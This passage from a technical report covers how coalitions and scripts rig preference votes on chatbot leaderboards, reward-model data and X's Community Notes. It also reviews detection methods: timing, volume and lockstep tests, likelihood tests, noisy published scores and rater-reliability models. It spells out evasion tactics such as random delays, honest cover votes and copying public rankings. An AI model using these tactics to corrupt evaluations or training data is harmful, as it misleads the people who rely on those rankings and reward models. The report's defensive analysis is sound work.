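The $440 pays for training a program that recognises the target model's responses. On a site with no defences, the attacker can then cast unlimited votes from one account.

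Each Community Notes account needs a phone number, so Selvam and colleagues took the $3 from the monthly price of cheap prepaid plans. The five cents per vote assumes ten seconds of work at California's minimum wage. If the system counts only a random 1% of eligible raters, an attacker needs about 100 accounts per counted vote, which raises the cost about a hundredfold.

The $30.50 price applies to notes that about ten ratings can move. In the simulations, fewer than ten ratings were enough to move up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores. The price also covers only votes on the note itself. Each simulated account rated 100 other notes to build a voting history, which would add $50 for ten accounts at five cents a rating. An attacker could spread these costs by using the same accounts on many notes, but X also looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously correlated.

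Preparing an attack takes almost no effort because X publishes its ratings and its scoring code. Hiding them would make an attack harder to plan, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to find weaknesses and propose fixes.

An arena can make each action more expensive for an attacker by refusing to count votes on prompts that someone has already used. Huang and colleagues estimate that this would add about $2.20 per action, because the attacker would have to prepare a new prompt and train a new program to recognise the target model's response to it. If all 206,000 prompts in their simulation had to be new, the cost would be about $453,000. If the attacker could reuse a prompt until it produced a vote, only the 3,127 votes would need new prompts, and the cost would fall to about $6,900. The rule may not help at all if the target model's text carries a hidden watermark that the attacker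 can detect.

### Log-in, rate limits and CAPTCHAs

Requiring people to log in makes each account harder to obtain and gives the operator a persistent identifier. Most honest users already have an email address or a phone number, so the requirement adds little work for them. But Huang and colleagues warn that people may use a site differently once they no longer feel anonymous, which would change the preferences the operator collects. Stricter checks, such as accepting only older accounts, also exclude some legitimate contributors.

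A rate limit caps the number of actions per account. With a limit of 20 prompts, for example, the same attack would take 10,300 accounts. Huang and colleagues suggest basing the limit on how much honest users do, perhaps the median, but a limit at the median would restrict the busier half of honest users. It also wouldn't hinder the coalition in the worked example, whose members make 100 comparisons each, like everyone else.

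CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs, raise the cost of each action by what a commercial solving service charges. They do not stop a coalition of real people, and no such measure can keep out an attacker with enough money to hire many people to vote. Selvam and colleagues consider CAPTCHAs counterproductive for Community Notes because they discourage honest raters and slow the correction of misleading posts.

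Driving away honest raters also makes a coalition's task easier. If log-in requirements and puzzles drove away half the honest raters on both sides in the worked example, the coalition would need only 38 votes to tie the contest instead of 76. Those measures would then have to double the cost of each coalition vote to keep the attacker's total cost the same.

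## Signals in the volume and timing of votes

An operator with a log of who voted on what and when can look for gaming without deciding whether any single vote was right. Most of these tests take little compute, and most work even when no two raters judge the same item. But they can also flag honest people, who may cast many votes, keep to favourite subjects and vote at the same time as others.

| Signal | How to compute it | Innocent causes |
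|---|---|---|
| Total volume | Votes per rater per day or project | Enthusiasm, full-time work |
| Concentration | Share of a rater's votes on one subject or model | Expertise, personal interest |
| Burst | Votes on an item or subject in an hour, against the usual number for that hour | News, a product launch, a new batch of items |
| Response time | Time from display to vote, adjusted for length | An obvious answer, a fast reader, an interruption |
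| Regular intervals | Standard deviation of the gaps between votes, divided by the average gap | Uniform tasks, a queue that loads at a fixed pace |
| Lockstep | Number of accounts that vote on the same items in the same short windows | Shared shifts, a team working through one batch |

### Counting a rater's votes

Total volume can't help identify the minority in the worked example, because every rater makes 100 comparisons. Where people vote as often as they like, honest totals vary so much that a high total is weak evidence of gaming. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed 184 million ratings by about 1.3 million contributors to X's fact-checking system. The average was about 140 ratings each, but roughly 20% of the contributors gave 80% of the ratings. Even among very active contributors, higher totals become rare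 only slowly. Contributors with twice 4,232 ratings are still about an eighth as common as those with 4,232, which is itself 30 times the average.

Nudo and colleagues inferred each rater's political leaning from how they rated notes on posts by Democratic and Republican accounts. The leanings of the two groups of raters differed much more among the most active tenth than among the least active. It is therefore common for a very active rater to always take the same side, and coordination is not needed to explain it.

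Concentration is more informative, since a coalition needs votes on its target and not votes in general. In the worked example, a rater should make about two target comparisons in every 100. If items arrive at random, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k when the expected number is μ:

P(k) = e^(-μ) × μ^k / k!

With μ = 2, an honest rater has a 1.7% chance of making six or more target comparisons, and the chance of making 30 or more is far below one in a trillion, so variant C is obvious. Variant A is invisible because its members make exactly the two target comparisons that the operator expects. Variant B is doubtful because a threshold of six would flag about three of the 190 honest raters along with the ten coalition members, making about one flag in four wrong. That error rate assumes the operator already suspects the right subject. Testing 50 subjects would produce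 about 160 flags on honest raters, so thresholds need correcting for the number of tests.

The Poisson formula also gives every rater the same expected number, which is wrong once people choose their own items. A nurse may pick medical questions and a programmer may pick code, so honest counts spread more widely than the formula allows. A common remedy is the negative binomial distribution, which lets the expected number itself differ from rater to rater. Its variance is μ + μ²/k, where k is now a fixed number that is small when interests differ widely. An operator can estimate k from the mean and variance of past counts:

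k = μ² / (variance - μ)

Suppose past counts of target comparisons had a mean of 2 and a variance of 6, which gives k = 1. The chance that an honest rater has c or more is then (2/3)^c. For six or more, that is 8.8%, or about 17 of 190 honest raters, so variant B's ten members can't be told apart from them by count. The chance of thirty or more is still only about one in 190,000.

The operator could instead count how many raters reach six votes. In variant B, about 27 would, compared with about 18 expected from past data. An excess that large occurs by chance about 2% of the time. It justifies looking into the subject but doesn't show which raters to question.

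Nudo and colleagues measured how strongly real raters concentrate on particular authors. They counted the different authors whose posts each rater had dealt with, then shuffled the authors at random and counted again. According to their fitted curves, someone who had given 500 ratings had dealt with about 230 authors, compared with about 360 after shuffling. If an operator used only the shuffled data as a baseline, ordinary raters would look suspicious. A fairer test is whether one rater departs from the shuffled data more than other raters do.

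Each subject should have its own baseline, because medicine attracts specialists and small talk probably doesn't. The baseline data should also predate the suspected gaming. If the operator fitted the negative binomial to data that already included variant C's coalition, the mean would rise to 3.4 and the variance to about 43. The probability of thirty or more target comparisons would then be about 1%, so even the most blatant version of the attack would seem only slightly unusual.

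### Recomputing the result without the most active raters

An operator can also test whether a result depends on the busiest raters, without judging whether those raters are honest. Selvam and colleagues describe how X recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters. If the new score falls below a set level, the note must gather more ratings before X shows it, so the check only delays an honest note.

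The check works best against accounts that a coalition reuses, since each new target moves those accounts closer to the excluded 0.1%. A group that creates new accounts for a single note would mostly escape it.

Community Notes depends heavily on its busiest raters. When Nudo and colleagues removed the ten most active raters and reran X's published algorithm, 4,587 of the 152,565 notes on public display lost their "helpful" status, and another 7,768 notes lost their "not helpful" status. They then removed 10,000 raters, about 0.8% of the total, although the paper gives a percentage a hundred times smaller. Of the notes with "not helpful" status before or after this removal, only 69% had it both times.

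These figures measure dependence on very active raters, not manipulation by them. Very active raters supply many ratings, and some notes would change status if that many ratings were removed from any group of raters. To separate the effect of volume from the effect of who the raters are, an operator can remove an equal number of ratings at random and compare the results.

The check needs adapting for the worked example, because a cut of 0.1% removes nobody from a pool of 200 and every rater has the same vote total. The operator could instead leave out the ten raters most active on the suspected subject. In variant C, that removes the whole coalition and lowers the pooled share for the trait from 66% back to 40%.

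In variant B, removing the ten raters who make the most target comparisons can backfire. If honest raters' counts of target comparisons have a variance of 6, about 11 honest raters make seven or more, so the ten most active are all likely to be honest. Removing them takes out about 90 honest votes and raises the coalition's share of target comparisons from 14% to about 17%.

### Bursts of votes

A public appeal for votes, like the ones on Telegram against Community Notes, can produce a burst of votes. An operator can look for bursts by comparing the number of votes on an item or subject in each hour with the usual number.

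Suppose a subject receives three votes an hour on average, and 12 arrive between eight and nine on a Tuesday evening. The Poisson formula with μ = 3 gives a 0.007% chance of 12 or more votes, or one in 14,000. But that average includes the nights, when hardly anyone votes. If Tuesday evenings usually bring eight votes an hour, the chance of 12 or more is 11%, so the 12 votes need no special explanation.

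The probability of a burst of votes depends on the variance of the hourly counts as well as their average. If Tuesday evenings average three votes an hour, with a variance of nine in past data, the chance of 12 or more votes in an hour is 1.9% under a negative binomial distribution. That is about 270 times the one in 14,000 chance under a Poisson distribution. An operator watching 500 subjects would run 84,000 hourly tests a week, so even an event with a one in 14,000 chance would occur about six times a week.

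A workable baseline therefore needs a separate average and variance for each hour of the week. It also has to follow the raters' time zones, because a service's busy hours will shift if it gains users in India. The operator should compare product launches with earlier launches. If those quadrupled the votes on related subjects for two days, the operator should expect 12 votes an hour during the next one instead of the usual three.

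Dividing a subject's votes by total traffic automatically corrects for some surges in volume. Twelve votes out of 400 in a busy hour are the same 3% share as three out of 100 in an ordinary one. But an appeal aimed at one subject would raise that subject's share, and so would a news story about it, so someone still has to find out what caused the rise.

### Response times and regular intervals

Two responses of 300 words each take nearly two and a half minutes to read at 250 words a minute. A vote after eight seconds suggests that the rater didn't read them, although one response may have been obviously broken in its first line. A fixed cut-off would penalise fast readers and reward people who leave the page open while they do something else. A better method is to predict how long each vote should take from the length of the text and the rater's usual speed, and then look for large departures.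 Taking logarithms of the times first keeps a few long interruptions from dominating the result.

Coalition members may vote unusually fast on target comparisons, because the shared goal has already settled their vote and they have less reason to read the responses. The operator can check for this by comparing each rater's speed on target comparisons with their speed on the others. Suppose a rater judges 100 comparisons, six of which are targets. If the subject has no effect on the rater's speed, the chance that all six fall among the fastest 50 is 1.3%. But experts and people with firm opinions may also be quick on their own subject, and a cautious member can wait before clicking.

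Regular intervals between votes suggest that a program is casting them. When votes arrive at random moments, the standard deviation of the gaps is about equal to their average, so the ratio of the two is close to 1. Breaks and separate sessions raise it. A script that votes once a minute, with a standard deviation of two seconds, has a ratio of about 0.03. An annotator working steadily through short, similar tasks would fall somewhere between the script and the random pattern. An attacker can defeat this test by adding random delays to the script.

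Long runs of the same answer are another mechanical pattern. Min and colleagues simulated an attacker on Chatbot Arena who abstained whenever the target model was absent. A given model appears in about 1% of contests, so it has a 37% chance of missing 100 in a row. The attacker therefore often produces long runs of abstentions. Suspending users after 100 identical answers removed about 80% of the attack's effect on the ranking. The attacker can avoid suspension by choosing answers at random when the target is absent.

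A paid rater may also paste both responses into a language model and copy its verdict. Copying takes about as long for 100 words as for 1,000, so the rater's times would hardly rise with the length of the text. An operator can estimate how each rater's time varies with length and look for raters whose times barely change. People who skim only the opening lines would show the same pattern, as would spammers who always pick the first response. Software that votes directly could avoid detection by waiting a plausible time before answering.

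Raters who consult the same model would share its preferences, so they would agree with each other more than independent people do and could look like a coalition without knowing of each other. They would also probably pass known-answer questions. Their votes could still distort the reward model, because one model's preferences would appear in the data as the preferences of many people. An operator who finds a group of raters with flat response times should ask how they work before treating them as conspirators.

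### Lockstep voting

Methods for finding accounts that act together come mainly from social networks, where people sell fake popularity. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that Facebook used against dishonest "likes" on its pages. The system relies on the fact that someone who sells likes controls a limited number of accounts and has to reuse them for many customers.

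CopyCatch looks for groups of at least n accounts that liked the same m pages, with the group's likes on each page falling inside one time window. Each page has its own window, so a group that promotes one page in January and another in July still counts. A tolerance setting allows accounts to miss some of the pages.

The search starts from a randomly chosen like and collects accounts that liked the same page at about the same time. It looks for other pages these accounts have in common, then alternates between moving the time windows to cover more likes and swapping in pages that more of the group liked. It repeats the whole process from thousands of starting points.

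Facebook's staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that the system had found, and concluded that all 22 involved deceit. With a sample that small, the true share of wrongly flagged groups could be as high as about 13%. Only five of the groups consisted of fake accounts. Malicious browser extensions had produced the likes in 13 others, and the rest came from malware, stolen passwords and trickery. Many of the accounts therefore belonged to real people who may not have known what was happening. Facebook removed some of their recent likes and stopped them from liking pages for a month.

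Beutel and colleagues also planted 20 attacks in artificial data, with limits of 50 accounts and 25 pages. One run flagged no innocent accounts and caught nearly all members of the larger attacks, but groups exactly at the limits were hard to find. Further runs from new starting points should catch more of these groups.

The limits also restrict how much an undetected group can do. Consider an attacker who controls N accounts and promotes M pages, and who gives each page as many likes as possible before moving on to the next. The number of likes available at once is:

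(m - 1)N + (n - 1)M - (n - 1)(m - 1)

The paper illustrates this with limits of 20 accounts, five pages and one week, which are not Facebook's real settings. An attacker with 1,000 accounts and 100 pages would get 5,824 likes, compared with 100,000 if voting were unrestricted. After that, most pages could gain only about three likes a day. A cleverer attacker might do better, but finding the best possible strategy is an unsolved problem in mathematics.

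Later work loosened the definition of lockstep. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, by Cao, Yang and colleagues, presents SynchroTrap, which clusters accounts that act similarly at around the same time. *ORFEL* (2015) applied the CopyCatch definition to product recommendations, including attempts to damage a rival's product. *HoloScope* (2017) combined the network of accounts and items with spikes in activity, and outperformed competing methods on data from the Chinese service Sina Weibo.

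CopyCatch has trouble with groups that overlap only partly, for example when some accounts promote pages A to C and others promote C to E. *The Art of Social Bots* (2019), a review of detection methods, reports that a successor, LockInfer, was designed for such groups and reached 99 to 100% accuracy. That figure applies to the attacks tested, and a coalition that knows the method can behave differently.

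A coalition gains little by adding honest votes as cover. *Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox* (2014) points out that CopyCatch ignores likes outside the shared block, so camouflage doesn't dilute the evidence. The 94 ordinary comparisons that each member makes in variant B wouldn't dilute it either. It is harder to choose the minimum size of a suspicious group, a problem the fBox paper also raises. A minimum of 20 accounts would miss a coalition of ten, but a minimum of ten could flag colleagues who work the same shift.

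Coordinated voting is also harder to detect in preference data than in page likes. Thousands of people can like one page, but a comparison often has between one and four votes, and chatbot users mostly judge answers to their own prompts. A group of ten accounts often can't all vote on the same comparison, so the operator has to look for accounts that vote on the same subject, or on the same pair of models, within the same hour.

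Coincidences are much more common when comparisons are grouped by broad subject. Suppose two honest raters each make six target comparisons, in six different hours of a 40-hour working week. On average, they will have 0.9 hours in common by chance. Beutel and colleagues say false positives are rare at Facebook because few of all possible likes ever occur, but comparisons grouped by broad subject are less sparse.

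### When a patient coalition escapes

Some sellers of fake likes already avoid these tests. *Combating Fraud in Online Social Networks* (2015) studied 1,408 ordinary accounts and 3,670 accounts from six of these sellers, known as "like farms". Some farms delivered all their likes in a short burst, but others spread them over longer periods and also liked popular pages. A clustering method similar to CopyCatch and SynchroTrap performed poorly against this second group, though the researchers did not test Facebook's own systems.

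The follow-up, *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017), detected the careful farms with high accuracy by analysing what the accounts posted on their timelines. A rater who only compares responses produces no such text.

A coalition can spread its votes over a longer period when the result isn't urgent. X normally locks a note's status after two weeks, and most people who see a post do so within about three days, so a slow campaign would miss its audience. But a company may collect preference data for months before it trains a reward model, and a vote in the first week can count as much as one in the last. In variant B, the coalition casts 60 target votes. Over four weeks, that is about two a day, added to about 14 a day from honest raters. If members vote at ordinary speed and at times that suit them, the burst, interval, response-time and lockstep tests won't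 detect them.

Coalition members who vote slowly still concentrate their votes, but so do honest specialists, so a longer record helps only up to a point in telling them apart. After 500 comparisons, a member of variant B has made 30 target comparisons, where the average is ten. Under the Poisson formula, the chance of that is about one in four million. But with the wider spread assumed earlier, 8.8% of honest raters reach three times the average after 100 comparisons, and 5.7% after 500. The figure levels off at about 5%, however long the record becomes, unless the operator assigns items at random.

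A coalition with enough accounts can avoid concentrating its votes. In the worked example, 38 members with two target comparisons each could supply the 76 votes needed for a tie. Each member would have exactly the expected number of target comparisons. In *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026) likewise found that activity counts perform no better than chance when manipulating and honest accounts have matching exposure. This approach requires nearly four times as many accounts as variant B, and the members still have to vote for the trait every time they see it.

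## Testing one rater's votes against everyone else's

When an operator can't detect manipulation from the volume and timing of votes, they can look at what each rater chose and work out how likely an honest person would have been to make the same choices. They can calculate this probability directly for the rater's whole record, or estimate a reliability parameter for each rater while fitting the scores. Both methods catch crude manipulation but are worse at detecting manipulators who vote honestly most of the time.

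### The likelihood test

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues propose a test that needs only the rater's votes and an estimate of how honest people vote. Let p_i be the probability that an honest rater would cast vote i the way this rater did. If votes are independent, the test statistic for n votes is:

T = -2 ln(p_1 × p_2 × ... × p_n)

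T grows as the record becomes less likely. To judge whether T is too large, the operator simulates many honest raters judging the same comparisons and calculates T for each. The p-value is the share of simulated raters whose T is at least as large as the real rater's. Huang and colleagues flag a rater when the p-value is below 1%.

In the worked example, honest raters choose the response with the trait in 40% of target comparisons, while coalition members choose it every time. For the target comparisons alone, the results are:

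| | Target votes per member | T | Chance that an honest rater votes the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 2 | 3.7 | 16% |
| Variant B | 6 | 11.0 | 0.4% |
| Variant C | 30 | 55.0 | About one in a trillion |

The test flags the members in variants B and C. It could never flag a member in variant A, because even five votes out of five for the trait have a probability just above 1%.

Including a rater's votes on the other comparisons weakens the test. Suppose honest raters split 70 to 30 on each of those comparisons. In variant C, a member's 30 target votes raise T by about 15 above an honest rater's average, but T also varies by about 7 from one honest rater to another. A typical member would have a p-value of about 1.7% and escape detection. In variant B, the target votes add only about 3 to T, far too little to detect.

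The operator can avoid this by testing each subject separately, but with 200 raters and 50 subjects that would take 10,000 tests, and a 1% threshold could produce up to 100 flags on honest raters. To keep the chance of even one such flag below 1%, the operator would need a threshold of one in a million. A rater would then need 16 target votes, all for the trait, to be flagged, so variant B would go undetected. An operator who already suspects a particular subject can test that one alone and keep the 1% threshold.

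### Choosing the baseline

The test depends on knowing how honest raters vote. If the operator takes the baseline from data that include the coalition's votes, the pooled share for the trait in variant B is 48% instead of 40%. The calculated chance that an honest rater chooses the trait six times out of six then rises from 0.4% to 1.3%, and the test flags no one.

In variant C, the coalition raises the pooled share to 66%, so the response with the trait becomes the likelier choice. T grows when a rater makes unlikely choices, so a rater who always makes the likelier choice gets the smallest possible T and a p-value of 1. The coalition's members would therefore look like the most ordinary raters in the pool.

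The test has this blind spot even when the baseline is accurate. Suppose 70% of honest raters prefer one response to another, and a coalition wants to widen that lead. If a coalition member votes for the leader in 30 such pairs, T takes its lowest possible value, although an honest rater would have only about a one in 44,000 chance of voting that way. An operator should therefore look for unusually small values of T as well as large ones. As with vote counts, the baseline should predate the suspected gaming or come from a solicited sample.

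The figures above also assume that every honest rater has the same 40% chance of choosing the trait. The average would still be 40% if a third of honest raters chose it 80% of the time and the rest chose it 20% of the time. But then 8.7% of honest raters with six target comparisons would choose it every time, about 21 times as many as if they all had the same 40% chance. A small p-value shows that a rater differs from the average honest rater, but honest dissenters also differ from that average.

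### Attackers who copy the crowd

Huang and colleagues used public data from Chatbot Arena to measure how many votes an attacker could cast from one account before the test detected the attacker. Their crude attacker always voted for the target model and chose at random when neither response came from it. The test could identify this attacker because honest users don't choose at random between a strong model and a weak one.

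A better-informed attacker easily avoided detection by using the public ranking to choose between the other models. The target model rarely appeared, so nearly all of this attacker's votes looked normal.

Min and colleagues repeated the test against their own simulated attacks. The test worked against an attacker that voted at random when the target was absent, and against one that used the full voting history to choose whichever vote would help the target most. But when this second attacker cast about 20% of its votes the way ordinary users would, the detection rate dropped to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect on the ranking. A third attacker, which relied only on the published scores, was hard to detect even without casting such votes.

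The attacker therefore gives up very little by adding honest votes. Hiding is even easier in the worked example, because coalition members don't need a ranking to copy. They can read the two responses and vote for the one they prefer whenever the trait isn't at stake.

### Publishing slightly wrong scores

To catch attackers who copy the ranking, Huang and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the scores before publishing them. An honest user votes on the responses and has no need of the scores, but a copier reproduces the errors. The operator knows the true scores and the published ones, so it can calculate how probable a user's votes are under each and divide one by the other:

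Λ = P(votes if the user copies the published scores) / P(votes if the user is honest)

If both probabilities are right, the Neyman-Pearson lemma guarantees that no other test catches more copiers at the same false-positive rate.

Suppose honest users prefer model X to model Y 60% of the time, but the published scores imply 40%, and a copier votes for X at the published rate. On average, the operator needs about 57 of the copier's votes on this pair before they are 100 times as probable for a copier as for an honest user. If the published scores imply 55%, the operator needs about 900.

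Large errors therefore catch copiers sooner but make the leaderboard less accurate. Huang and colleagues found that more noise improved detection but increased the average number of places by which it moved a model in the ranking.

The noise also has to be hard to remove. If each account sees different random errors, an attacker with many accounts can average them out. Showing everyone the same errors prevents this, but then every honest reader sees the same wrong ranking. Companies that collect votes to train a reward model usually have no public scores to add noise to. The method also can't catch coalition members who supply their own honest judgements as cover.

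### Chatbot Arena's original test

Chatbot Arena already had a test for anomalous users before these attacks appeared in print. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, describe how it compares each new vote with earlier votes on the same pair of models. A vote for the first model counts as 0 and a vote for the second as 1. The p-value for a single vote is:

p_i = (1 + number of earlier votes at least as high) / (1 + number of earlier votes)

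After j votes, the test adds up the evidence with a method devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher:

M_j = -2 × (ln p_1 + ln p_2 + ... + ln p_j)

The system flags a user if M_j is too large to be likely under a chi-squared distribution with 2j degrees of freedom, whose mean is 2j. It checks each user at five random points in their first 100 votes, so that nobody can plan around the checks.

In a small trial, Chiang and colleagues hand-picked 25 users who had typed meaningless or highly repetitive prompts, such as "hi" 100 times, and added 25 ordinary users with at least 50 votes each. At the stricter of two settings, the test flagged 13 of the anomalous users and one of the ordinary ones. Most of the 12 anomalous users it missed behaved oddly only some of the time. The paper reports a true positive rate of 90%, but this is roughly the share of flagged users who were anomalous.

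This test couldn't catch a member of the coalition in the worked example. If a vote for the trait counts as 1, each one has a p-value of about 0.4 and adds 1.83 to M. The chi-squared average rises by 2 with each vote, so M falls further below it as the member keeps voting for the trait. If a vote for the trait counts as 0, its p-value is 1 and it adds nothing. Fisher's method assumes that p-values from honest votes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but votes with only two possible values can't produce that spread. The 30 votes in variant C have a probability of one in a trillion, yet they give an M of 55, below the average of 60.

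*SciArena* (2025), which describes a platform where people rate AI answers to questions about scientific literature, adopted the same procedure. Chiang and colleagues called their version a first step. They also tried variants with a firmer mathematical basis, but found they caught too few users.

Even a better test would have little data on each rater on a public site. By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. If an attacker spread votes thinly over many accounts, no single account would have enough votes to test.

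### Discarding unlikely votes

Testing users fails when an attacker has many accounts, so Min and colleagues also tried testing individual votes. Their filter predicts each contest from past scores and discards a vote for the underdog if the favourite's predicted chance of winning exceeds a threshold.

The filter reduced the gains from rigging but didn't eliminate them. The two strongest attacks raised the target model by nine and ten places with the threshold at 90%, and by six and seven places with the threshold at 70%.

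In the worked example, the filter would discard nothing on the target comparisons. Honest raters favour the response without the trait by 60 to 40, so a vote for the trait isn't surprising enough to remove. The filter is weakest on close comparisons, which are also where coalitions have the most to gain, because a few votes can change the result.

It can also do harm by discarding honest votes. If honest raters prefer one response to another by 80 to 20, a threshold of 70% discards the votes of the 20% who disagree. The favourite then appears to win every time, and its score keeps rising. That may not change the order on a leaderboard, but a reward model trained on the filtered votes would learn that nobody prefers the second response.

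### Estimating scores and reliability together

Instead of deciding whether to flag a rater, an operator can estimate how much each rater's votes reveal about the shared scores. Shejole and colleagues do this with the reliability parameter β_s, which multiplies the score difference between responses w and l for rater s:

P(w beats l | rater s) = σ(β_s(r_w - r_l))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(-x)), the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. If the score difference is 0.41, a careful rater (β = 1) prefers w 60% of the time, a spammer (β = 0) 50% and an adversary (β = -1) 40%. A rater with β = 0.5 prefers it 55% of the time.

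An older method, Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues published in 2013, describes unreliable raters differently. It supposes that a rater follows the shared scores with probability η and the reversed scores otherwise:

P(w beats l | rater s) = η_s σ(r_w - r_l) + (1 - η_s) σ(r_l - r_w)

In Crowd-BT, an η of 1 describes a careful rater, 0.5 a random one and 0 an adversary. On the close pair above, a rater with an η of 0.75 also prefers w 55% of the time. The two models differ when one response is obviously better. If a careful rater would choose it 99% of the time, a rater with a β of 0.5 chooses it 91% of the time, but a Crowd-BT rater with an η of 0.75 only about 75%. Crowd-BT therefore fits raters who sometimes click without reading, while β fits raters who read the responses but have trouble with close calls.

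The scores and the reliability parameters are both unknown at the start, and estimating either requires the other, so the usual solution is to alternate between estimating them. Suppose six raters judge the same ten pairs, and the score difference is the same in every pair. Four careful raters choose the better response eight times each, a spammer chooses it five times, and an adversary chooses it twice.

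1. Give everyone a β of 1 and fit the scores. The better responses get 39 of the 60 votes, or 65%, so the score difference is ln(65/35), or 0.62.
2. Keep the scores fixed and find the β between -1 and 1 that makes each rater's votes most probable. The careful raters get 1, the spammer 0 and the adversary -1.
3. Keep these values fixed and fit the scores again. The spammer's votes no longer count and the adversary's count in reverse, so the better responses have 40 of 50 votes. The score difference rises to ln(80/20), or 1.39.
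4. Repeat until nothing changes. In this example, the second round gives the same values as the first.

The method corrects the scores without using questions with known answers, but it relies on the majority being honest. Reversing the sign of every score and every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so we can't tell from the votes alone which side is adversarial. If most raters had voted for the worse responses, the method would have classified them as careful.

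### How well reliability models work

In August 2026, Shejole and colleagues published BoRaEM, a method that uses a quadratic approximation at each step so that every update has an exact formula. They tested it on 250,249 comparisons in which 4,091 workers looked at photographs of two faces and chose the older person. The true ages were known, so the answers could be checked, which is rarely possible with preferences.

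On the original data, BoRaEM ordered 79.21% of the pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for the plain Bradley-Terry model. The gain is very small, but the data collectors had already used easy questions to remove careless workers.

The researchers then added artificial spammers until they made up 44% of the workers. Some chose at random, some always picked the same side, and some gave reversed answers. BoRaEM and two related methods held up best, followed by Crowd-BT, while the plain model became much less accurate. BoRaEM was also about 20 times faster than Crowd-BT on the original data. On a smaller dataset of 11,763 comparisons about the difficulty of reading passages, Crowd-BT did slightly better.

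*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2025) found a similar pattern with BBQ, a method that assumes each rater judges properly on some comparisons and chooses at random on the rest. The researchers resampled the raters thousands of times and checked how often each method picked the same best item as a reference ranking. On image comparisons by unscreened raters, BBQ did so 61% of the time, compared with 32% for Crowd-BT and 24% for a model that treated all raters alike. With screened raters, all three methods scored at least 97%. Two of the three researchers worked for a company that sells this kind of rater assessment and funded the image study.

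Reliability estimates also need enough votes from each person. Aczel and colleagues found that BBQ had little advantage with few raters or few comparisons per rater. They suspect that Crowd-BT did worse on the full image dataset because its crowdsourced raters had made fewer than 40 comparisons each. In simulations by Shejole and colleagues, every method became less accurate when the same number of comparisons was spread over more workers, and Crowd-BT declined fastest.

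According to *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019), Crowd-BT partly compensates for sparse data by adding an imaginary item and an imaginary perfect rater, who judges that item to win once and lose once against every real item. This stops an item with only one or two votes from getting an extreme score, but adds no information about the real raters.

Preference data for reward models are even sparser. A response may appear in only one comparison, so its score has to come from the reward model. Shejole and colleagues leave this case to future work.

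### A coalition member with a good reliability score

The artificial adversaries in these experiments reversed all their answers. A member of the coalition in variant B votes honestly on 94 comparisons out of 100. BoRaEM's formula shows why the other six hardly matter:

β_s = (sum of d_i) / (2 × sum of κ_i d_i²)

Here d_i is the score of the response the rater chose minus the score of the one they rejected, and κ_i is a weight of at most 1/4. A rater who mostly chooses the higher-scoring response therefore gets a positive β.

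Suppose again that honest raters split 70 to 30 on all other comparisons, which means a score difference of 0.85. The member's 94 honest votes then add about 32 to the top of the fraction. On the target comparisons, the coalition has already reduced the score difference to 0.07, so six votes for the trait subtract only about 0.4, and the member's β is about 0.98. With 100 comparisons each, careful raters' β would vary by about 0.26 by chance, so nobody could pick the member out.

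Correct scores for the target comparisons would help only slightly. With the honest raters' difference of 0.41, the member's β would fall to about 0.90, which is still well within the range for careful raters.

Variant C is much easier to spot by counting target comparisons, but its members score even higher on reliability. The coalition has shifted the shared scores in its favor, so its members now choose the higher-scoring response in all 30 target comparisons. If the method has no upper limit on β, their β rises to about 1.56, compared with about 0.98 for an honest rater.

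*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) notes that such models give more influence to annotators with high estimated precision. Here, the extra influence would go to the coalition. Refitting the scores with the new values would increase the trait's lead from 0.68 to about 0.79, even though the method is meant to protect the result. Capping β at 1 prevents this effect, but coalition members would still count as fully reliable.

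Published data show the same dependence on consensus. In the image study by Aczel and colleagues, raters who agreed more with the final ranking tended to get higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.72 among unscreened raters. Such scores can help find people who click at random. They are less useful for finding coalition members, who agree with the consensus on nearly every item and may have helped create it on the others.

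### Reliability by subject

Giving each rater a separate reliability parameter for each subject would prevent honest votes on cooking from making that rater's votes on flattery look reliable. But in the worked example, 200 raters and 50 subjects would need 10,000 parameters, and the dataset has only 20,000 votes, or two per parameter.

With so few votes, the estimates would vary widely. An honest rater has a 16% chance of choosing the trait in both of two target comparisons, which would make them look like a determined adversary. Operators can reduce this problem by starting from a prior, an assumption about the parameter that only a fair amount of evidence can overturn. The figures below use a prior that a rater's reliability on the subject is 1, give or take 0.5, and assume that the operator knows the honest scores for the target comparisons.

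| Target votes, all for the trait | Estimated reliability on the subject |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.66 |
| 30 | -0.40 |

In variant C, the member's votes on the subject would now count against the trait. In variant B, the member would keep about two-thirds of the normal reliability, and so most of the influence. Relying more heavily on the votes would lower that figure but also penalize honest raters for chance results.

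Without a prior, the operator would need about 400 target comparisons from each rater to estimate reliability to within 0.25. On a subject where honest raters split 70 to 30, about 100 would be enough. Reliability is hardest to measure where opinion is closely divided, because even a careful rater's votes then look nearly random.

The scores for the subject must also come from a source the coalition can't dominate, such as a solicited sample. Variant C's pooled scores would again make members seem more reliable than honest raters, this time on the subject they were gaming.

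Coalition members are biased and not careless, so a parameter for bias may describe them better. Shejole and colleagues discuss BARP, a method that Ferrara and colleagues published in 2024, which adds a personal preference for certain groups of items to the score difference. If the items with the trait form one group, the formula becomes:

P(response with the trait wins | rater s) = σ(score difference + b_s)

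An average honest rater has a b of 0, and someone who chooses the trait 80% of the time has a b of about 1.8. An operator could estimate an ordinary rater's b to within about 0.4 from 30 target comparisons, but only to within about 0.8 from six. BARP has no parameter for carelessness, and it lost much of its accuracy when Shejole and colleagues added spammers. An honest dissenter who likes the trait would also have a high b.

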